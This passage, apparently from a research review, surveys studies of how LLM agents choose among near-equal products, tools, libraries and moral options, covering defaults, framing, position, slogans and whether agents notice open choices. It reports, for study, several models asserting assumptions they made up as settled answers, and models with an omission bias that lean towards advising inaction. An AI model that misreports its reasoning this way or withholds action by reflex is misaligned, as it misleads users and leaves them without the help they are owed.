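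In the other result, Montero-Porras and colleagues found that the "pre-selected" sentence had more effect when the default did not match a model's favourite number. The average net pull in the extraction game was 0.58 for these defaults and 0.25 for matching ones. In the contribution game, it was 0.50 and 0.25. This seems to count against the idea, because one might expect a default to have less effect when it has to overcome a preference for something else.

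This could also happen because a number the model already favours has less room to rise. Suppose a default always adds the same five logits to the pre-filled number. If the model would otherwise choose that number 2% of the time, the default raises this to 75%, a net pull of 0.73. If the model would otherwise choose it 90% of the time, the default raises this to 99.9%, a net pull of only 0.10.

Some models also rarely chose their favourite without a default. Montero-Porras and colleagues defined a model's favourite as the most likely of the numbers they tested as defaults, so the model could have preferred a number they didn't test. GPT-5.4's favourite in the extraction game was 30, but that default had a net pull of 0.95, so GPT-5.4 can't have answered 30 more than about 5% of the time without a default. Llama 3.3's favourite contribution had a net pull of 1.00, so Llama 3.3 almost never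 gave that answer without a default.

Neither comparison shows whether defaults have more effect when preferences are weak. A better test would measure how many logits a number gains from being the default and how far it was behind the model's top choice when there was no default.

The models also had to answer immediately, because the experimenters switched off reasoning in the GPT models and told all the models to give only a number. An agent that worked out the payoffs first might form a clearer preference and follow the default less, as the newer models did in the basket game.

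### Groceries already in the basket

Agents often encounter defaults on web pages, where they can keep a default by leaving the selection unchanged. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested such defaults with 3,600 agents that clicked through a simulated online grocery shop. The prompt told each agent to learn about the two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes, milk and coffee, and select the one it preferred. For a third of the agents, the shop had already selected one product in each category.

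Half of these agents found one set of products selected, and half found the other set. If the default had no effect, the agents would therefore buy the preselected product about 50% of the time overall, even if they strongly preferred some products to others. They actually bought it about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with high reasoning. The results for each model come from 100 agents at each setting:

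| Model | Kept the default, reasoning off | Kept the default, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |

Reasoning removed the effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash, weakened it in GPT-5.4 and made little difference in most of the others. With high reasoning, agents were slightly more likely to buy a product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction, so reasoning does not generally protect them against cues on a page.

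The reasoning setting may also have changed how much some models reasoned less than it did for others. Halimeh and colleagues checked this by asking the models to count letters in real and invented words. Overall accuracy rose from 80% to 99% with high reasoning, but both Claude models got every answer right even with reasoning off. They usually spelled out the words in their visible answers, so they could still work through the problem without the separate reasoning step. This could explain why the setting hardly changed the Claude agents' purchases, but not why they kept so many defaults.

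Weak evidence suggests that preferences mattered. Halimeh and colleagues estimated how strongly each agent tended, across its six choices, to buy either all the products in the tracked set or none of them. A model may do this because it likes one set better. The tendency was weakest in the two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which also kept the most defaults with reasoning off. It was strongest in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept the fewest.

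We would expect this pattern if defaults mattered more to models with weaker preferences. But six models are too few to establish that, and an agent could also be consistent because it habitually kept or changed every default. Comparing each model's choices between the same two products with and without a default would be more informative.

### Asking whether to act or not to act

Wording can influence an agent even when no option is filled in. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied this in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, using moral dilemmas, where there may be strong reasons on both sides. In the first of their four studies, as described by Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, they gave the same 13 dilemmas, including one about reporting unethical practices at work, to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o,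 Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting would help more people. Preferring harm or loss caused by inaction to harm or loss caused by action is called *omission bias*.

A model that answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" may prefer inaction, or it may just tend to say "no". To separate the two, experimenters also have to ask the question the other way round. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Should I report my colleague?" 30% of the time and "yes" to "Should I keep quiet?" 40% of the time. It then favours reporting 30% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The average of 45% shows a slight preference for inaction, and the 30-point difference comes from the tendency to say "no". This method is like an order-swap test, but it reverses the wording of the question instead of the order of the options.

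The second study reworded the dilemmas in this way and found both biases in the models, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. Cheung, Maier and Lieder noted in a preprint that GPT-4o was an exception and did not tend to say "no". A third study used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, switching between asking about doing something and asking about not doing it produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points in people's answers. In the four models, the gap ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

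These dilemmas are closer to the choice that Sartre's pupil faced than to a choice between two similar hotel rooms. People's answers barely changed, which suggests that strong reasons on both sides don't necessarily make someone easy to sway. However, a dilemma that looks difficult to an experimenter can still have an obvious answer for many of the people who read it.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the biases came from. The version trained as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, but the version without that training and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. At least in this model family, chatbot training seems to have introduced the biases. Perhaps models learn that "no" and "don't" are safe answers, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

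An agent with an omission bias might also be reluctant to change a pre-filled value. But giving advice about a dilemma is different from filling in a form, so a test of one may not predict the other. These studies tested models from 2024, and the gaps could be smaller or larger in current models.

Even the labels on the options can affect a model's moral judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements do not hold up, because the experiments did not separate those judgements from biases caused by how the options were presented.

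### The same game under another description

Researchers have also tested framing in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An experimenter can describe the game as, for example, a joint project or a competition without changing the payoffs.

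Montero-Porras and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engel, Großmann and Ockenfels, who tested differently framed versions of this game. When only machines played, framing effects could be strong and were similar in kind to those in human experiments.

Such effects are not necessarily mistakes. A player who reads that the game is a joint project might reasonably expect the other player to cooperate. That expectation doesn't change which move earns more in a single game, but it matters to a player who wants to cooperate with anyone willing to do the same.

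## What decides when agents choose between similar products or tools?

Most of the experiments so far varied one influence at a time, but a shopping agent sees each product's price, rating, position and perhaps a slogan all at once. Experimenters can find out which of these determines the choice by removing the real differences between two products one by one.

### Two products in two tabs

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how agents choose between products using ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them. They ran 17 models through more than 80,000 trials in a mock online shop. Each agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to add the best product to the cart. The instructions told it to visit both tabs and write down what it found. A trial ended when the agent added either product to the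 cart or had taken ten actions.

The shop had three versions, each with 50 pairs of products:

- *Original*: both products came from the same category, with ratings at most 10 points apart out of 100 and prices at most 50% apart.
- *Matched ratings*: new pairs with equal ratings.
- *Matched ratings and prices*: the same pairs as in the second version, but ABxLab also made their prices equal.

In two thirds of the trials, one page also included a sales cue, such as "This product is a best seller!" Even in the last version, the products had different names and descriptions, so an agent could still have a reason to prefer one.

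The table shows how many percentage points more often an agent bought a product when it viewed that product first rather than second, and when the cue was on that product rather than on its rival. An order effect of −47 means the agent bought the first product it viewed about 26% of the time and the second about 74%.

| Model | Viewed first: original | Ratings matched | Prices matched too | Sales cue: original | Ratings matched | Prices matched too |
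|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −26.5 | −39.5 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | −2.2 | −12.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

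Across all 17 models, the median size of the order effect, ignoring its direction, rises from 10 points to 19 and then to 27. The last step is the better evidence because only the products' prices changed. Order had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro when the prices differed and it favoured the cheaper product by 75 points, but it had a large effect once the prices were equal. The bonus model predicts this pattern, but a few AI models did not follow it. In Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the order effect shrank when the prices became equal.

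Cherep and colleagues infer that many agents choose the higher-rated product, turn to price only if the ratings are equal, and respond to a slogan only if the prices are equal too. In o3, for instance, the cheaper product's advantage rose from 15 points to 83 once the ratings were equal. Buying the cheaper of two equally rated products is sensible, so only the response to slogans looks arbitrary.

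The direction of a difference mattered more than its size. Once one product was clearly cheaper, a further price cut had only a modest effect. The bonus model doesn't predict this, because in that model a bigger price gap always reduces the effect of order. The result suggests that agents partly follow simple rules, such as "take the cheaper one", instead of weighing amounts.

Most models in the matched versions favoured the product they viewed second. The agents started on the right-hand tab, so this could also be a preference for the left-hand tab. Another possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that agents may choose the second product because they are still on its page after reading both and can buy it without switching back.

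### Exceptions to the order effect

Order had no statistically significant effect on GPT-5, o3 or the two Llama 4 models in either matched version. The sales cue did affect GPT-5 and o3, by about 50 points when ratings and prices were equal. Neither order nor the cue had much effect on Llama 4 Maverick, so it may have been choosing by the remaining differences in the descriptions.

A model that ignores order with two options may still respond to it with three. In a smaller test, Cherep and colleagues gave six models 20 sets of three products whose ratings and prices were not matched. GPT-5, o3 and Llama 4 Maverick were 28 to 32 percentage points less likely to choose a product when it was first in the list.

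GPT-4.1 Nano, by contrast, hardly reacted to ratings, prices or cues. It bought the first product it viewed about 96% of the time, even when the ratings and prices matched. It may often have bought before comparing products.

Some of the sales cues were also relevant to the choice. The strongest was an endorsement by Wirecutter, a product-review site, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller claim. A free second item changes what the shopper gets for the money, so an agent that responds to it may be choosing well. Others, such as a warning that the product cannot be returned, provide useful information. The average effect of the cues therefore combines reasonable responses with arbitrary ones. Yet every cue shifted choices significantly when ratings and prices were equal, including "This product is a limited edition", which gives most buyers little reason to want it.

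### What the human comparison can show

Thirty people recruited online also made 50 choices each between the same products. Viewing order changed their choices by 4 points, a higher rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4 and a cue by 9.9. Only the effect of the cue was statistically significant. The average effect of the four influences was about 7 points in people and 13 to 31 points in the models.

People made these choices only in the original version of the shop, so we don't know whether order and slogans would also have affected them more when ratings and prices matched. The wine tasting suggests they might have. The people also used a simpler interface than the agents' browser.

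Another difference is that 30 people have different tastes, while repeated trials with one model are more like repeated choices by one shopper. If half of the people always buy the cheaper product and half treat a high price as a sign of quality, the average effect of price is zero even though price decides every purchase. The human figures are therefore good evidence that a group of buyers is hard to push in one direction, but weaker evidence that individual buyers are hard to influence.

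### One stated preference

The user in these trials had not said what mattered to her. Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models one sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products."

That sentence nearly eliminated the other influences. When the user valued expert recommendations, the agents almost always bought the product with the expert endorsement and mostly ignored price and rating. When she did not trust them, the endorsement had almost no effect on the agents and sometimes made them less likely to choose the product. When she did not care about other customers' ratings, price had more influence.

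This is some of the best evidence that slogans influence agents because users haven't stated a preference. The models could disregard an endorsement, but they had little reason to without a preference to follow. However, the analysis covers cues, ratings and prices, not viewing order. If two products have the same price, a user's tight budget gives the agent no reason to choose either one, so viewing order might still determine the choice.

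Most people on a tight budget would pay a euro more for a much better product, but these agents let the stated preference settle the choice instead of weighing it against other factors. If a traveller mentions that she sleeps badly, an agent might book the courtyard room even if it costs far more than she would want to pay for quiet.

### Eight products on a shop page

An agent on a real shopping site usually starts with a page of results. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock shop called ACES, which shows eight products in two rows of four. The products were copies of Amazon listings in eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and fitness watches. The agent received a screenshot and instructions to choose something for a typical person, because the user had given no requirements.

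For each category, the experimenters generated 500 pages with the products in random positions. They also varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags such as "Sponsored" at random, so they could separate the effect of position from the appeal of the products. They fitted a choice model of the same logit form as the softmax, with terms for the row and the column. Its estimates imply the following shares for eight identical products, each of which would get 12.5% if position had no effect:

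| Model | Most favoured position | Share | Least favoured position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but each favoured a different column, so a seller could not buy one position that was best for every agent. The favoured row also changed between versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the bottom in the preview to the top in the official release. Position effects remained when the agent received a ranked list of product data instead of a screenshot, so they don't come only from how models read images. Telling the agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce them.

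The models' choices depended on more than position. With the positions shuffled, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The models concentrated their stapler purchases on a few products, and none ever chose the ones from Amazon Basics or Arrow. These patterns must come from the listings or from what the models had learned about the brands. Human shoppers differ in taste and would presumably spread their purchases more widely. This difference matters for competition if many people delegate their shopping to the same model.

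Allouah and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small-improvement test, showing agents listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. When one listing was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time, GPT-4o more than 25% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 63%. When one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to 29% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. The agents failed less often when the differences were larger.

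Otherwise identical products can't be incomparable, so these failures must have another cause. The model may have overlooked the difference, or a favoured position may have outweighed it. Given these results, the rule that the size of a difference hardly matters to agents may hold only once the difference is large enough for the model to notice and use.

### What a slogan is worth in money

When two products are otherwise equal, a strong reason and a trivial one can both decide almost every choice, so a choice rate can show that a slogan has an effect without showing how strong it is. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) solves this problem by making agents weigh the slogan against price.

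The researchers showed a model two products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. The *price equivalent* of the sentence is the smallest premium at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time. For example, if the model chooses equally often between $100 headphones without a slogan and equivalent $113 headphones with one, the slogan's price equivalent is 13%.

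To keep other influences from distorting the result, each product carried the sentence equally often and appeared first equally often. The models replied with only "Left" or "Right". The main dataset covers 113,472 trials with seven models and two product categories. These are some of the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones:

| Sentence added to one product | Chosen when prices were equal | Price equivalent |
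|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (on the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

The sentence about the serial number gives a buyer no reason to want the headphones, but it determined nearly every choice when prices were equal. A price premium of about 2% was enough to cancel this effect. So when two options are nearly tied, an agent that always chooses the same one may have almost no preference for it.

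The last row is a framing effect, since both sentences describe the same return rate. At equal prices, agents chose the favored wording less often than the favored options in the other rows, but they kept choosing it at a much higher premium. The effect appeared only with certain models and wordings. This framing did not affect Llama 3.3 (70B), and GPT-4o did not accept a higher price for "25% of shoppers" over "1 in 4 shoppers".

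In the simplest model, if a sentence adds δ logits to a product and each extra percent on the price subtracts λ logits, the sentence's price equivalent is the premium at which the two effects cancel, δ/λ percent. A high price equivalent can therefore mean that the sentence has a large effect or that the model is barely sensitive to price. When one of two otherwise identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose it in 1% of trials and Amazon's Nova Micro chose it in 44%. Nova Micro still preferred the "best-selling" headphones at more than double the price, but this probably reflects its weak sensitivity to price more than the strength of the slogan.

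### The price of coming first

The same method can measure the effect of position. Across 14,976 trials, GPT-4o chose the first option 56.3% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the added sentence was worth less than 3%. Both averages include trials in which one product cost up to 26% more, where price usually determined the choice. When prices were equal and there was no added sentence, every model chose the first option almost every time.

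In the price-sensitive models, however, first position had the same effect as a price difference of at most 3.2%. The equivalent difference was 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 (8B). For the price-sensitive models, we could therefore treat two products as close enough for position to decide between them if their prices differ by less than about 3% and they are otherwise equal.

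These figures come from six pairs of products per category, and rewording the request changed them by several points. Buecheler and colleagues therefore trust the rough order of the sentences more than the percentages. They found the same general pattern in Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option directly instead of writing text. Jev chose the first option 60% of the time. At equal prices, several different sentences won every trial, though their worth for headphones ranged from 1.5% to 16.6%. Expert recommendations were worth only 1.5% to Jev, compared with 19.8% to GPT-4o.

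### Taking the first offer

Sometimes options arrive one after another, and an agent can buy before it has seen them all. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), some agents acted for customers and others for restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay.

Agents chose the first offer to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some of the tests. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 when it was hiring contractors, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

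By contrast, the stronger models showed little bias towards any position in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose three identical businesses about equally often wherever they appeared, while the small Qwen3-4B chose the third-listed restaurant 57% of the time. A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those from the mock shop page. On the shop page, the agent had to buy straight from the list. In the market, the list only determined which businesses the agent could contact, and it bought after a conversation.

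Bansal and colleagues think that the agents accept the first satisfactory offer instead of comparing offers. If so, the agents aren't breaking ties in the usual sense, because they never find out whether the offers are tied. Taking the first of several identical offers saves time and doesn't hurt the customer. But an agent that pays at once would do the same if a better offer were about to arrive, and businesses would gain more by replying quickly than by improving what they sell.

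GPT-4o was tested in three of these experiments, and the position it favoured depended on the task. It preferred the product it viewed second in browser tabs, the product it read first in a single prompt, and the first offer it received in the market. In the tabs and the market, choosing the favoured option also let the agent finish in the fewest steps. A tendency to finish early could explain both of those results, but not the preference for the first product in a prompt, where every answer is one word long.

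### Interchangeable tools

Agents also choose which tools to use. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and the agent has access to five weather services that could all answer. The user doesn't care which one the agent calls, and the agent usually has no evidence that one is better.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten such groups of five services, with 100 requests per group. Each request appeared five times with the list rotated, so that every service came first once. To measure how uneven the choices were, they used the formula

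δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to service i. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to move to make all shares equal. It is 0 if the model spreads its choices evenly and 0.8 if it always picks the same service. The same formula works for places in the list.

Every model chose unevenly, both among services and among positions in the list. The models' average unevenness ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for services and from 0.17 (Qwen3 235B) to 0.50 (DeepSeek-V3.2) for positions. In most groups, a model either strongly favoured one service or tended strongly to pick by position, usually the top of the list. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no service dominates.

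This pattern follows partly from how the scores are calculated. A model that always calls the same service will pick each place in the list equally often as the list rotates, so its position score must be zero. Likewise, a model that always picks the first place must have a service score of zero. The scores therefore show which influence was stronger, but not how strong the weaker one was. A model with a clear favourite could also strongly favour certain positions, but not enough to change its choice.

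The services could all do the job, but the models often favoured the same ones. The best predictor of a service's popularity was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but this and six other features together explained less than 40% of the variation. When the experimenters scrambled the description of the most popular service in each group, about 42% of Gemini's choices moved to a different service, so some of the apparent preference was a response to wording.

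Training may also explain some of these choices. To test this, the experimenters continued training a small model, Qwen3 (8B), on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with information about one language-identification service. That service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and ended at 12.8%, about twenty times where it started but still below the 20% an even spread would give. This is direct evidence that exposure during training can influence the choice between equivalent options, and that it isn't the whole explanation.

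### Languages and libraries that nobody specified

A programmer who asks a coding agent for a web server may not say which *library*, or package of ready-made code, to use, and there are often several good ones. The agent isn't choosing from a list, so position can't affect its choice. It has to produce a name from what it has learned.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, to start various projects, and collected 100 responses from each model per project. For a Python web server, 88% of the responses used Flask, an established library, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer one that was gaining popularity faster. Five of the eight models used Flask in every response, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI slightly more often than Flask.

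They also asked for five projects in which speed or control over memory matters, such as a low-latency trading platform, without naming a programming language. Python is usually a poor choice for these because it runs slowly, but it was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for fast and safe programs.

Here habit not only broke ties but often overrode the models' own recommendations. When Twist and colleagues asked the same models which language would be best for each project, the top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of 40 cases. The models could give reasons for another language but still wrote Python. Some of this may be defensible, since Python is easy to read and many users know it, but readability was not part of the request, and the models did not rank Python highly when asked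 directly.

The likely source is training data, although model developers rarely publish what they train on. Python is only one of many widely used languages on GitHub, a large public store of code, so Twist and colleagues suspect that developers give it extra weight when they select data or train on feedback.

Newer coding agents also have habits. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) prompted Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 times with open-ended requests in real projects, without naming any tools. Its most common choice, which appeared in 12 of 20 tool categories, was to write its own code instead of using an existing product. For example, when they asked for *feature flags* (switches that turn parts of a program on for some users), it built a system from scratch.

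Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up with the newer Claude Fable, found that custom code made up 21% of the model's picks. But Fable chose Stripe for every payment system and GitHub Actions every time it set up automatic testing and release. Among JavaScript libraries for working with databases, it picked Drizzle 13 times as often as Prisma.

*Precedent or Intent?* (2026), a study of coding agents, shows how to separate such habits from the influence of existing code. It removes every relevant example from a project, asks an agent to add a new feature in repeated independent sessions, and records the option the agent chooses in more than half of them. In one test, the feature had to return a task's ID as either a number or text. All four models returned a number. The agents may have had a slight reason for this as well as a habit, because the project's database already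 stored the ID as a number and leaving it unchanged was simpler.

Like GPT-4o's choice of the headphones with a serial number, these consistent picks may reflect weak preferences. An agent that always chooses Stripe might switch for a small advantage. The coding studies did not offer agents such an advantage, but Amplifying varied the software that a project already used. The most common pick changed with that software in 13 of the 20 categories, so many of these habits change when something in the project favours a different tool.

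## Can an agent notice that nothing settles the choice, and say so?

An agent that buys whichever product comes first could still serve its user well if it recognised the near-tie and said so. The user could then state a preference or tell the agent to pick. To recognise a near-tie, the agent has to notice when what it knows about the user doesn't settle the choice. If the choice depends on the agent's own values, it also has to notice when those don't settle it.

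### Questions that a ranking does not answer

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models recognise gaps in what they know about someone's preferences. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B a ranking of up to 200 items, then asked questions, some that the ranking answered and some that it did not.

Some questions compared bundles of items. Suppose a traveller ranks four hotel extras from best to worst: a quiet room, breakfast, a gym and parking. One hotel offers the quiet room and parking, and another offers breakfast and the gym. The ranking settles the comparison only if each extra at one hotel can be paired with one at the other so that the same hotel has the better extra in every pair.

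1. Pair the quiet room with breakfast. The first hotel wins.
2. That leaves parking against the gym, and the second hotel wins.
3. Pair the quiet room with the gym instead. The first hotel wins, but parking then loses to breakfast.
4. No pairing lets either hotel win twice, so the ranking leaves the question open.

The traveller might care far more about quiet than about breakfast, or only slightly more, and a ranking doesn't show which. If the first hotel offered the quiet room and the gym, and the second offered breakfast and parking, the ranking would settle the choice, because the traveller prefers quiet to breakfast and the gym to parking.

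With complete rankings of 50 items, all four models answered every settled comparison correctly. On the open ones, GPT-5.2 recognised in 17% of responses that it couldn't decide, and the other three models never did. In 83% to 100% of responses, the models chose the bundle whose best item ranked higher. By this rule, the first hotel wins because of its quiet room. All four models followed it in every response when one bundle held a single highly ranked item and the other held many lower-ranked ones, sometimes more than 20.

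Comparing the best items first is a defensible guess when each bundle has two items. But the models presented it as an assumption in at most 17% of responses, so a user would rarely learn that the model had made up the rule itself. When the models could write and run code, they stopped making mistakes on long lists, but they got every bundle comparison wrong where nothing settled the choice, because they wrote their assumptions into the program.

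Models flagged a gap more often when an item was visibly missing from the ranking. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B did so in 33% to 53% of responses when the question concerned an item the person had never ranked. They did so in at most 2% of responses about open bundles, even when the prompt described the ranking in ordinary sentences about food.

### Calling a settled question open

The same models can also make the opposite error. In another test, the prompt listed separate comparisons, such as "trains over buses" and "buses over planes", and asked how two items compared. The question is settled if a chain of comparisons links the two items, and open otherwise. Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a free format and as multiple choice with the option "there is not enough information to decide". The table shows the share of correct answers with 100 items and 150 comparisons, where the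 settled questions required a chain of length nine.

| Model | Settled, free format | Settled, with the option | Open, free format | Open, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B answered "not enough information" to most settled questions. Both got every question right when the chain had length three, so they probably stopped searching too early on longer chains. Their high scores on open questions are therefore weak evidence that they detected missing information, since a model that always answered "not enough information" would score 100% on those questions.

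The explicit option helped Gemini and had no drawbacks. Claude went from recognising none of the open questions to recognising all of them, but it also started calling two thirds of the settled questions open. If both kinds of question were equally common, Claude's overall accuracy would rise from 50% to about 67%, but an agent with this habit would keep asking its user about things she had already made clear.

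An option like this gives a model a way to report a gap, but it also suggests that there may be one. Gemini may have needed only a way to report gaps, while Claude seems to have reported them too readily because of the suggestion. Telling the models not to make assumptions, or showing them worked examples, did not reliably fix the problem either.

### Can an optimiser find two options incomparable?

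The travellers in these examples may have definite preferences that the model hasn't learned. Wang is concerned with choices that would stay open even with full information, like the one that Sartre's pupil faced. His argument that agents designed as optimisers can't recognise such choices, which he calls the *Identification Problem*, runs as follows:

1. An optimiser chooses by looking for the best option, given its objectives.
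2. One way to do this is to give each objective a weight and add everything up into a single score.
3. Of any two scores, one is higher or they are equal. The agent's ranking is therefore complete.
4. A single score therefore can't represent incomparable options.
5. The other way is to keep the objectives separate and list the *Pareto-optimal* options, those that no alternative beats on one objective without doing worse on another.
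6. Such a list doesn't show how its members compare. Two options may both be on it because they are equal, because they are incomparable, or even though one is clearly better overall.
7. Neither method, then, can identify incomparable options.

Suppose an agent scores the courtyard room 8 for quiet and 4 for its view, and the river room 5 for quiet and 7 for its view. With equal weights, both rooms total 12. Raising the courtyard room's score for quiet to 8.1 breaks the tie, so by the small-improvement test the agent is indifferent between the rooms and could never be torn between them as a person might be.

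This is a good argument against a single fixed score, but Wang's own proposal shows that the limitation comes from that design. He suggests giving an agent several scoring rules, each with slightly different but acceptable weights, and treating a choice as hard when the rules disagree. The courtyard wins 6.4 to 5.8 with 60% of the weight on quiet, but the river wins 6.2 to 5.6 with 40%. Raising the courtyard's score for quiet to 8.5 doesn't end the disagreement, so the agent now passes the test for incomparability. Wang offers this as a concept and has not built it.

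### Does the argument reach language models?

A language model can reply that a choice is hard, and Wang accepts that his argument may not apply to it directly. A model's logits score every possible reply, but they rank the replies, not the hotel rooms. The reply "I can't rank these rooms" can get the highest score. If the model must answer "1" or "2", that reply is unavailable, and the ranking of replies looks like a complete ranking of rooms.

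Wang answers that a language model predicts text and plays the part of a decision-maker, so it may not be making a choice. It doesn't want to see Gaudí's buildings or save money on a holiday. Whether the model really chooses matters for the philosophy of choice, but it matters less to a user whose agent has just paid for a room.

He also thinks a model's behaviour alone can never distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty, because what makes options incomparable is a matter of reflection on values. An even split between two answers, for example, could come from any of the three. He points out that economic studies of models assume a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, and that studies of dilemmas don't separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty.

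Developers could in principle train a model to predict which choices people find incomparable. Wang doubts this would work in practice, because records of past choices don't show why people chose, and few people are familiar with the concept of incomparability. A small panel of experts could label the choices, but the experts would not represent everyone else.

These replies show only that nobody has demonstrated that language models can identify incomparable options. Models may still be able to, so Wang's claim that all current agents have the Identification Problem goes further than his argument. Researchers could partly check the claim by running the small-improvement test, with growing discounts, on choices that a model calls hard.

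### Picking without resolving

Wang's second claim, the *Resolution Problem*, is that an agent that did recognise a hard choice could not resolve it and could only pick. Resolving a choice, in his sense, means forming a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. Since the agent's current objectives don't favour either option, it would have to change those objectives. People can do this. If Sartre's pupil deliberated and decided to fight, he would partly remake himself, which he would not do by tossing a coin. Wang holds that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a comparable way. Some systems modify their own goals to a limited extent, but under rules that people designed for human purposes.

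He takes this last premise as a fact about current technology without trying to prove it. He is also unsure whether anyone should solve the problem, since an agent that can rewrite its objectives might drift away from what people want, and some decisions about values may be for people to make. An agent choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona can just pick one. It can hand graver choices back to a person, though Wang notes that a self-driving car often has no time to do so.

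### How often do agents ask?

An agent hands a decision back to the user by asking a question. Several recent benchmarks leave out a detail that matters to a simulated user, then record whether the agent asks about it. They test whether agents notice an unstated preference, but not whether they can recognise that a user doesn't care.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 130 tasks on a simulated phone, and gave them a record of the user's past activity. If the user asks for a table at her usual restaurant, the record shows which restaurant she means, but only she knows how many people are coming. The agents asked for between 11% and 44% of the details that only the user could supply. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required operations but got everything right in only 48% of tasks. Where possible, the intended answer differed from the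 app's pre-filled value, so accepting the default was unlikely to work. Adding a separate phase for questions raised both the success rate and the share of questions that were unnecessary.

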